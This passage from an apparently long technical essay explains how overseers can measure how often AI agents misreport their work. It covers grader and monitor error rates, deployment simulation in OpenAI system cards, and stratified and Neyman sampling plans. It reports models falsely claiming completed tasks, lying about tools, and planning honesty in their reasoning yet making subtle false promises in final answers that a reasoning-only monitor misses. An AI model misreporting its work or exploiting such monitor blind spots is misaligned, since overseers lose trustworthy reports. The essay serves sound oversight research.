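If the monitor's error rates were the same for both models, the improvement was at least as large as the flags suggest. But the monitor may have caught a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's deception. At a deceptive share of 5%, its sensitivity would have to have fallen from 84% to about 24% for there to have been no improvement. Other evidence makes such a large fall less plausible. In coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't overcome, OpenAI classified 17% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% for o3. With broken browsing tools,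 the figures were 11% and 61%. But OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure on tasks of this kind, so these results may overstate its improvement elsewhere.

In April 2026, OpenAI added a test of how well another model could infer behaviour from written reasoning. On average, gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3. This makes a hidden fall in sensitivity even less likely, although the test covered other behaviours and did not measure the original monitor's error rates. Overall, the evidence favours a real improvement of uncertain size.

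### Deployment simulation and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has since adopted *deployment simulation*, which removes one source of unequal error. Researchers take real conversations with an existing model, remove its last response and have a new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then label the new responses. If researchers run two models on the same conversations, neither can look better just because users gave it easier work.

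Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used the method to forecast how often four GPT-5-series models would misbehave after release. One category, misrepresenting work completion, covers false claims to have completed a task or answered a question. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 281 cases per 100,000 responses, and the graders found 259 in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across all categories was off by a factor of 1.5.

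These checks test whether the simulation predicts what the graders will flag, but not whether the graders are accurate, because the same graders labelled both the simulated and the real responses. If they missed half of all misreports in both sets, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly and both would still be half the true rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders, which OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, may be imperfect.

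If a grader wrongly flags even one in 1,000 accurate responses, about 100 of the 259 cases are false alarms. In another category, lying about tools, the rate rose from 65 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 207 for GPT-5.4. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in the grader's false-alarm rate would produce the same rise without any change in behaviour. Reviewers can rule this out with little work by checking a sample of each model's flagged responses, since these include all the false alarms.

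Using the same graders for every agent is still much better than comparing figures from different monitors. The 2.1% in the GPT-5 card is about eight times GPT-5.4's rate of misrepresented work, but this doesn't show that the models improved, because the two figures come from different monitors and use different definitions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, misrepresented work completion about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in a deployment simulation. Both models responded to the same GPT-5.5 conversations. OpenAI judged the difference unlikely to be due to chance, but its test was fairly lenient and did not adjust for the number of categories compared.

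A fall in the grader's sensitivity could produce the same result. OpenAI doesn't report that sensitivity, but if it was 0.84 for GPT-5.5, the same as for the monitor in the GPT-5 system card, a fall to 0.59 would reduce correct flags by 30% with no change in behaviour. If 19 of every 100 flags were false alarms and their number stayed constant, sensitivity would have to fall to 0.53 to reduce total flags by 30%.

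A different measurement gives some evidence that sensitivity fell. The card reports that a monitor reading only the models' reasoning caught a smaller share of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 on two sets of tests, one with unreliable tools and one with impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol more often treated the tool failure as temporary or planned to disclose it, and then presented unverified work as complete in its final response, which the monitor couldn't see.

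OpenAI doesn't show that the deployment simulation used this monitor. Williams and colleagues' graders could read the reasoning as well as the final response they were labelling, so a similar grader might catch these cases. Averaged over all the tests, the two models were about equally easy to monitor from their reasoning. The 30% fall may therefore be real, but we can't be sure because the card gives no error rates for the grader on either model.

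The card also illustrates how an agent's improvement can make a monitor less sensitive. In a test of false promises to keep working in the background, GPT-5.6 Sol made so few that each result rested on only two to five cases. In those cases, the reasoning often included a plan to avoid such a promise, but the final answer contained a subtle one.

Suppose an old model makes 100 misreports, of which 70 are blatant and 30 subtle. A monitor that catches 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones catches 72. If training removes 60 of the blatant misreports, the monitor catches 18 of the remaining 40, so its sensitivity falls from 72% to 45%. The number of flagged misreports falls by 75%, although the actual number falls by only 60%.

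### Verifying a subsample for each agent

The remedy is to verify a random subsample of each agent's reports and calculate each rate from that agent's own checks. Return to agents A and B, with true rates of 5% and 8% and a monitor that catches 80% of A's misreports but 40% of B's. Each files 10,000 reports, and the overseer verifies 200 flagged and 400 unflagged reports from each. Typical results would be:

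| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged | 590 | 504 |
| False among 200 flagged reports checked | 136 (68%) | 127 (64%) |
| False among 400 unflagged reports checked | 4 (1%) | 20 (5%) |
| Estimated misreport rate | 5.0% | 7.9% |

The stratified estimate puts the agents back in the right order, with an estimated gap of about 3 points (approximate 95% interval 0.7 to 5.3). Almost all of the gap comes from the unflagged reports, since the monitor is about equally precise for both agents.

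The overseer must also keep the two agents' checks separate. Pooling them would give a misreport rate of about 66% for flagged reports and 3% for unflagged ones. Applying those rates to each agent's flagged and unflagged reports gives estimates of 6.7% for A and 6.2% for B, which again ranks the agents in the wrong order, even though the overseer verified 1,200 reports without error.

Verification itself can introduce errors that differ between agents. A reviewer who knows which agent wrote a report may judge it more leniently or strictly, so the overseer should hide the agent's name and apply one written standard to both. If the agents keep different kinds of logs, the overseer should decide in advance what counts as proof for each, and report the share of unresolved cases separately. Where possible, both agents should attempt the same tasks. Otherwise, the overseer can compare them within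 each kind of task, then combine the results, giving each kind the same weight for both agents.

A new model needs its own subsample of reports to verify, even if it uses the same tools and monitor as the old one. Until those checks are complete, the overseer can publish the change in flags, along with how far the monitor's sensitivity would have to fall to account for the whole change.

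## How many reports to verify and how to divide the checks

The number of reports an overseer needs to verify depends on the decision that the result will inform. With simple random sampling and no monitor, some common goals take these numbers of checks:

| Goal | Random checks |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 4% to within one percentage point | about 1,475 |
| Detect the difference between one agent's 4% and another's 6% | about 1,860 from each agent |
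| Show that a rate is below 1% | 299, with no misreports |
| Show that a rate is below 0.1% | 2,995, with no misreports |

### Estimating one rate

With n random checks, the standard error of a rate r is √(r(1 − r)/n). Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin that the overseer wants for a 95% interval, and solving for n, gives:

checks = 1.96² × r(1 − r) ÷ margin²

With a rate of 4% and a margin of one percentage point, the required number of checks is 3.84 × 0.0384 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,475. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The total number of reports matters much less. The invented company, with 20,000 reports, needs about 1,370 checks, while a company with two million would need about 1,475. If several checks come from the same session, the overseer must also multiply the result by the divisor given earlier for clustered checks.

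The formula requires a guess at the rate, but a wrong guess has a limited effect on the margin. If the true rate turns out to be 8%, 1,475 checks still give a margin of 1.4 points. The choice of margin matters more. A one-point margin, though useful when the rate is near 4%, is useless when it is near 0.5%, where the overseer would want a margin set as a fraction of the rate. Estimating any low rate to within a quarter of its value takes enough checks to find about 60 misreports, which means 1,475 checks at a rate of 4% and about 15,300 at 0.4%.

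### Comparing two agents

When an overseer verifies n reports from each of two agents, the variance of the difference between their rates is the sum of the two separate variances. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, called 80% *power*, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives:

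checks per agent = 2.80² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

For rates of 4% and 6%, this is 7.84 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 checks per agent. Telling 4% from 5% would take about 6,740 checks per agent. With 600 checks per agent, an overseer would detect the difference between 4% and 6% about 36% of the time, so finding no difference would be poor evidence that the agents misreport equally often.

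### Showing that misreports are rare

A customer might let an agent handle payments only if fewer than 1% of its reports are false. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no misreports in n random checks would be 0.99 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at 299 checks. An overseer who finds no misreports in 299 random checks can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995 checks for a limit of 0.1%. The number of checks needed is approximately three divided by the limit.

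This calculation puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because only the upper limit matters here. The two-sided exact interval described earlier would require 368 checks for the 1% limit instead of 299. If the verifier catches only 90% of misreports, the overseer needs 332 checks under the one-sided calculation.

Requiring no misreports makes the test hard to pass even for agents well below the limit. An agent with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The overseer can instead allow at most one misreport in 473 checks, which gives the same 95% confidence and lets the agent with a 0.1% rate pass 92% of the time.

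The overseer has to choose between these tests in advance. If an overseer plans 299 checks, finds one misreport and then extends the sample to 473, an agent with a true misreport rate of 1% has two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly approving it rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### How much a monitor saves

A monitor helps by sorting reports into groups with different misreport rates. Among the company's 18,000 "done" reports, 40% of the flagged ones are false, compared with 2% of the others. The number of flagged reports in a simple random sample varies by chance, which adds uncertainty to the estimate. *Proportional sampling* removes this source of uncertainty by checking the same fraction of each group. Of 600 checks, 33 would go to flagged reports and 567 to unflagged ones.

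The part removed is the variance between the groups:

share flagged × share unflagged × (difference in misreport rates)²

For the company, proportional sampling removes 0.0556 × 0.9444 × 0.38², or 0.0076, of the variance. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 4.1% is 0.0394, so this is a 19% reduction. The fraction removed equals ρ², the squared correlation between flag and truth. The company would need about 1,225 checks instead of 1,515 to estimate its 4.1% rate to within one percentage point.

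Tenenbein's estimate gives almost the same saving with a simple random subsample, because it corrects for the number of flagged reports afterwards. Adding this correction to proportional sampling helps little. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested sampling plans on collections of AI answers that people had already judged in full. They hid the human judgments, revealed only those each plan selected, and measured how close each plan's estimate came to the full average. When they sorted the items into ten groups by an automatic judge's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a simple weighted average.

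### Why most checks go to unflagged reports

Proportional sampling is not the most precise way to divide the checks. In the variance formula given earlier, each group contributes (share × standard deviation)² ÷ checks. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(r(1 − r)), which is 0.49 for flagged reports and 0.14 for unflagged ones. One more check in a group lowers that group's contribution by about (share × standard deviation)² ÷ checks². If this gain is larger in one group than in the other, moving a check there improves the estimate. At the best division the two gains are equal, which happens when:

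checks in a group ∝ share of reports × standard deviation

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the rule is called *Neyman allocation*. For the company, the products are 0.0556 × 0.49 = 0.027 for flagged reports and 0.944 × 0.14 = 0.132 for unflagged ones, so about 100 of the 600 checks should go to flagged reports and 500 to unflagged ones. This gives a standard error of 0.65 points. Simple random sampling would need about 930 checks to match it.

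Flagged reports get only a sixth of the checks because unflagged reports outnumber them 17 to 1. A flagged report is still about 3.5 times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one (10% against 2.9%). In the company's earlier plan of 200 flagged and 400 unflagged checks, one more unflagged check would have reduced the variance about six times as much as one more flagged check.

Neyman allocation depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before verification, and estimating them from a monitor's confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues used the judge's scores to predict how much human verdicts would vary within each group. This reduced the error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems compared with proportional sampling, but the change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In one of the worst cases, the judge scored the answers in its top group as almost certainly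 good, so the plan cut that group's labels from 25 to five, although people had rejected 23% of the group's answers.

Better estimates for most systems did not lead to better choices between them either. With 250 labels per system, the score-based plan identified the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. The accuracy of a ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems, and the score-based plan had made the estimates for six systems worse.

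### Estimating the rate or catching misreports

An overseer who wants to correct false reports would divide the checks quite differently, because a flagged report is 20 times as likely to be false as an unflagged one. The table compares ways for the company to spend 600 checks:

| Flagged checks | Unflagged checks | Overclaims found | Standard error | Equivalent random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
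| 33 (proportional) | 567 | 25 | 0.73 points | 740 |
| 100 (Neyman) | 500 | 50 | 0.65 points | 930 |
| 200 | 400 | 88 | 0.69 points | 830 |
| 300 | 300 | 126 | 0.78 points | 650 |
| 550 | 50 | 221 | 1.87 points | 110 |
| 600 | 0 | 240 | no estimate | none |

Precision changes slowly near the best division of checks. Checking 200 flagged reports instead of 100 finds 38 more overclaims and raises the standard error by only 0.04 points, which many overseers would accept. Beyond 300 flagged checks, the estimate quickly becomes less precise.

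Tax authorities face the same conflict. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service audits a stratified random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. It does not use the audits of suspicious returns to estimate how much income individuals misreport. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and an overseer can expect a similar complaint about using 500 checks to find ten overclaims. But those 500 checks provide the only evidence about the 340 overclaims that the monitor missed.

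If the company has the capacity, verifying all 1,000 flagged reports serves both purposes. The flagged group then contributes no sampling error, and checking about 670 unflagged reports brings the margin down to one point. Neyman allocation reaches the same margin with about 980 checks in total, about 700 fewer, but finds about 330 fewer overclaims.

### How many reports to monitor for each one verified

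Running a monitor also costs something, so an overseer with a very large number of reports may not want to run it on all of them. Tenenbein worked out the best ratio for his design, in which the overseer monitors N reports and verifies a random n of them. His variance formula, given earlier, rearranges to:

variance = r(1 − r) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Verifying more reports reduces the first term, and monitoring more reports reduces the second. At the optimum, an extra dollar spent on either lowers the variance by the same amount, which gives:

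n/N = √[(cost of monitoring ÷ cost of verifying) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

Suppose monitoring a report costs one cent and verifying one costs $10, a ratio of 1 to 1,000. With the company's ρ² of 0.19, the formula gives √(0.001 × 4.2), so the company should verify about 6.5% of the reports it monitors. With $6,000, it could monitor about 9,100 reports and verify 590 of them, for a standard error of 0.74 points. Without the monitor, the same money would pay for 600 checks and give a standard error of 0.81 points.

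The exact ratio of monitored to verified reports is not critical here. If the company monitored all 18,000 "done" reports and verified 582, the standard error would still be 0.74 points, and the company would have the monitor's result for every report. The price of the monitor matters more. With a correlation this weak, adding the monitor to a random-sampling plan saves money only if monitoring a report costs less than about a twentieth of verifying one. A monitor that reads long logs with a large model could easily cost more than that.

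*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for prediction-powered inference. It replaces (1 − ρ²)/ρ² with MSE/(V − MSE), where MSE is the monitor's mean squared error and V is the variance of the truth. With raw flags, the company would ignore the monitor, because the flags are wrong for 5.2% of reports, which makes the MSE 0.052, and V is only 0.039. If the company first replaces each flag with the misreport rate it implies, 40% or 2%, the rule gives 6.5% again. An overseer should therefore recalibrate a monitor's output before deciding that it is worthless.

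### Unequal costs and unequal harm

Some reports take more work to verify than others. The best division then becomes:

checks in a group ∝ share of reports × standard deviation ÷ √(cost per check)

Suppose a flagged report takes four times as much work to check as an unflagged one, because its log is harder to interpret. Because of the square root, the ratio of flagged to unflagged checks should then be half what it would be if every check took the same work. With the work needed for 100 flagged and 500 unflagged checks, the company could do about 65 and 640 instead, which lowers the standard error from 0.65 to 0.62 points.

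Misreports also differ in how much harm they do. An overseer can give each report a severity weight and estimate total harm instead of the number of misreports. Suppose 500 of the company's 17,000 unflagged reports concern payments, the company counts a false payment report as 20 times as harmful as any other, and 2% of both kinds are false. Each group's share of the checks should be proportional to its number of reports × severity × standard deviation. The standard deviation is the same for both groups, so the split is 500 × 20 = 10,000 for payments to 16,500 for the rest. Payments therefore get about 190 of the 500 checks, although they make up 3% of the reports.

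With this division, each false report found adds about 53 units to the estimated harm, whichever kind it is. A proportional sample would include only about 15 payment reports, and each false one would add 680 units, while a false report of any other kind would add 34. The estimate would then depend largely on whether any of those 15 were false.

Like strata, severity weights have to come from information available before verification, such as the amount of a payment. Otherwise the reviewer's opinion of a misreport could change how much it counts. Verifying a larger share of the high-severity reports makes the estimate of the ordinary misreport rate less precise. In this example its standard error rises from 0.65 to 0.78 percentage points, so an overseer who needs both figures has to compromise on how to divide the checks or verify more reports.

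### Setting each report's chance from its score

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) applies the idea behind Neyman allocation to individual items. A model predicts the truth for each item, and the paper shows that the best probability of checking an item is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's error. If a monitor gives each report an accurate probability s of being false, that size is √(s(1 − s)), the same standard deviation as before.

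Each report then contributes to the average as follows:

contribution = score + (truth − score) ÷ chance of verification

The second term applies only to verified reports, and truth is 1 for a misreport and 0 otherwise. Take a report with a score of 0.10 and a 1 in 20 chance of verification. If the overseer doesn't verify it, it contributes 0.10. If the overseer verifies it and finds it false, it contributes 0.10 + 0.90 × 20, or 18.1. If the overseer finds it accurate, it contributes 0.10 − 0.10 × 20, or −1.9. The average contribution over all reports is an unbiased estimate of the misreport rate, even if the scores are poor.

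Under this rule, a report with a score of 98% has the same low chance of being checked as one with a score of 2%, since the overseer can predict the result of either check. Reports with scores near 50% are the most likely to be checked. This conflicts even more sharply with the goal of catching misreports, because an overseer who wants to correct them would start with the 98% report.

In experiments on opinion polls, census data and protein research, Zrnic and Candès found that their method could use over 80% fewer labels than sampling without a model. They also describe a version that updates the model as labels come in. But the method is unreliable when the model is confidently wrong. If a report with a 1 in 2,000 chance of verification is checked and turns out to be false, it counts as about 2,000 overclaims, or 11% of the company's "done" reports. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical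 Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce very noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into each item's chance of being selected.

Zrnic and Candès's own, simpler remedy is to mix the score-based chances with a uniform chance, by default half and half when the model is updated during the checks. If the company did this with 600 checks for 18,000 reports, every report would have at least a 1 in 60 chance of being verified, so no verified report could stand for more than 60 reports in the estimate.

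Active sampling does not reliably beat a good simple plan. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues on 19 question-answering systems, the robust version had a lower error than uniform sampling inside the same procedure for 18 of the systems. It had a lower error than proportional sampling from ten score groups for only four, and a version of the original method did so for seven. The robust version also fixes only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the label budget in about 48% of runs. An overseer with a hard limit on reviewers' time should start with score groups and adopt active sampling only if it does better on past data.

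Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues take rater costs into account in active sampling. Their optimal rule sends each item to the expensive rater with a probability proportional to the cheap rater's expected error, and always sends items whose expected error is above a threshold. They tested it by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. With settings taken from comparisons between other models, the rule needed about 40% of the budget that using only the expensive rater would have required for the same accuracy. On the full set of comparisons, though, most of that saving came from mixing the two raters at a well-chosen fixed rate, and choosing items actively added fairly little.

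### The limit on savings from automatic judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, with yes-or-no verdicts and labels for a uniform random sample, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many verdicts the judge supplies. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, so in that case the judge can at most halve the number of labels.

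Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models, which may be better at a task than any available judge. Their theorem also covers monitors for rare misreports, but there, whether its conditions hold depends little on ability. If an accurate report counts as a success, the company's agents succeed in 95.9% of "done" reports and the monitor's verdict is right for 94.8%, so the conditions hold. A monitor that flagged nothing would be right more often than this one, so the agreement rate is a poor measure of a monitor's value.

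For misreports, the second condition can be checked from the monitor's precision. The monitor makes at least as many errors as there are misreports exactly when its precision is 50% or less, meaning its false alarms equal or outnumber its correct flags. This is because its errors are its false alarms plus the misreports it missed, and the misreports are those it caught plus those it missed. The company's monitor has a precision of 40%, and its actual ceiling is only 1/(1 − 0.19), or 1.24. Even if it caught every overclaim at that precision, the ceiling would be 1.6.

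In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two on a general-knowledge test, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is higher when judging is much easier than the task. This may well be true of a monitor that can read tool logs. At the company's misreport rate, a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 80% precision would allow a factor of 2.7. The sensitivity and precision that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra imply a factor of nearly four on their data.

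The company can also exceed the ceiling by sampling non-uniformly. Neyman allocation makes its 600 checks as informative as 930, a factor of 1.55, while the same monitor has a ceiling of 1.24 under uniform sampling. Dorner and colleagues note that their ceiling still applies within each group. They found that using a judge again after stratification rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half, compared with stratified sampling that made no further use of the judge.

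The 60% saving that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues report falls under the theorem's exceptions, because their cheap rater was a small model trained to imitate the expensive one, which was also a language model. An overseer whose expensive check is a database query or a human review should expect a smaller saving.

### A staged plan

An overseer starting without any data can work in four stages.

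1. **Pilot.** Verify a small random sample from every group to get rough misreport rates. Liu, Zou and colleagues spent a fifth of the budget on this, or two labels per group if that was more.
2. **Allocation.** Use the pilot rates in the Neyman formula, with a minimum for every group.
3. **Main sample.** Draw the remaining checks at random within each group and calculate the weighted estimate.
4. **Continuing checks.** Verify a fixed random share of reports from then on, with a new minimum for each new model version or change in the mix of tasks.

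The company's groups should include the "not done" reports. If 5% of those are false, the Neyman formula assigns about 90 of the 700 checks to "not done" reports, 105 to flagged "done" reports and 505 to unflagged "done" reports.

The main danger at the second stage is a pilot that finds no misreports in a large group. If the company checked 50 unflagged reports, it would have a 36% chance of finding none. The estimated standard deviation would be zero, so the formula would assign no further checks to the group that contains nearly half the overclaims. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) analyses the same failure in experiments that compare two treatments. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that after a small pilot, Neyman allocation can do worse than an equal split when the groups vary about equally or when outcomes include rare extreme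 values. Rare misreports resemble the second case, since nearly every check gives the same result.

One remedy is to calculate each group's standard deviation from the Bayesian average described earlier. A pilot with no misreports in 50 checks then gives an estimated rate of 1 in 52, or 1.9%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant of 0.75 to every group's estimated standard deviation, which brings the division much closer to proportional sampling. The method still saved an average of 22.9% of the labels in tests of language models. With the same constant, the company would give flagged reports about 45 of its 600 "done" checks, and the plan would still be as precise as about 820 random checks.

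Pooling pilot and main results can also bias the estimate. If a group's pilot sample happens to contain too few misreports, the group gets few further checks, and the low result keeps much of its weight. If the sample contains too many, the group gets more checks, which shrink the error. The combined estimate therefore tends to be too low. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used pilot results to set the allocation and pooled all the labels, 95% intervals for the 19 question-answering systems contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time.

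The company can avoid this by using last month's results to divide this month's checks, so that no result affects its own weight. Reusing old data is much safer here than in the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the old rates no longer apply, the division of checks will be less efficient, but the estimate will remain unbiased because it uses only the new results. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also saved more by borrowing settings from other models than by using 200 labels to learn them from scratch.

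At the fourth stage, verifying a fixed share of reports gives too few early checks of a new version. Two percent of 20,000 reports is 400 checks, but 2% of a new version's first 1,000 reports is only 20. If the old rate is known to be 4%, about 235 random checks of the new version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. The company should therefore verify at least 235 randomly chosen reports from each new version before returning to the fixed share, even if the monitor raises no more flags than before.
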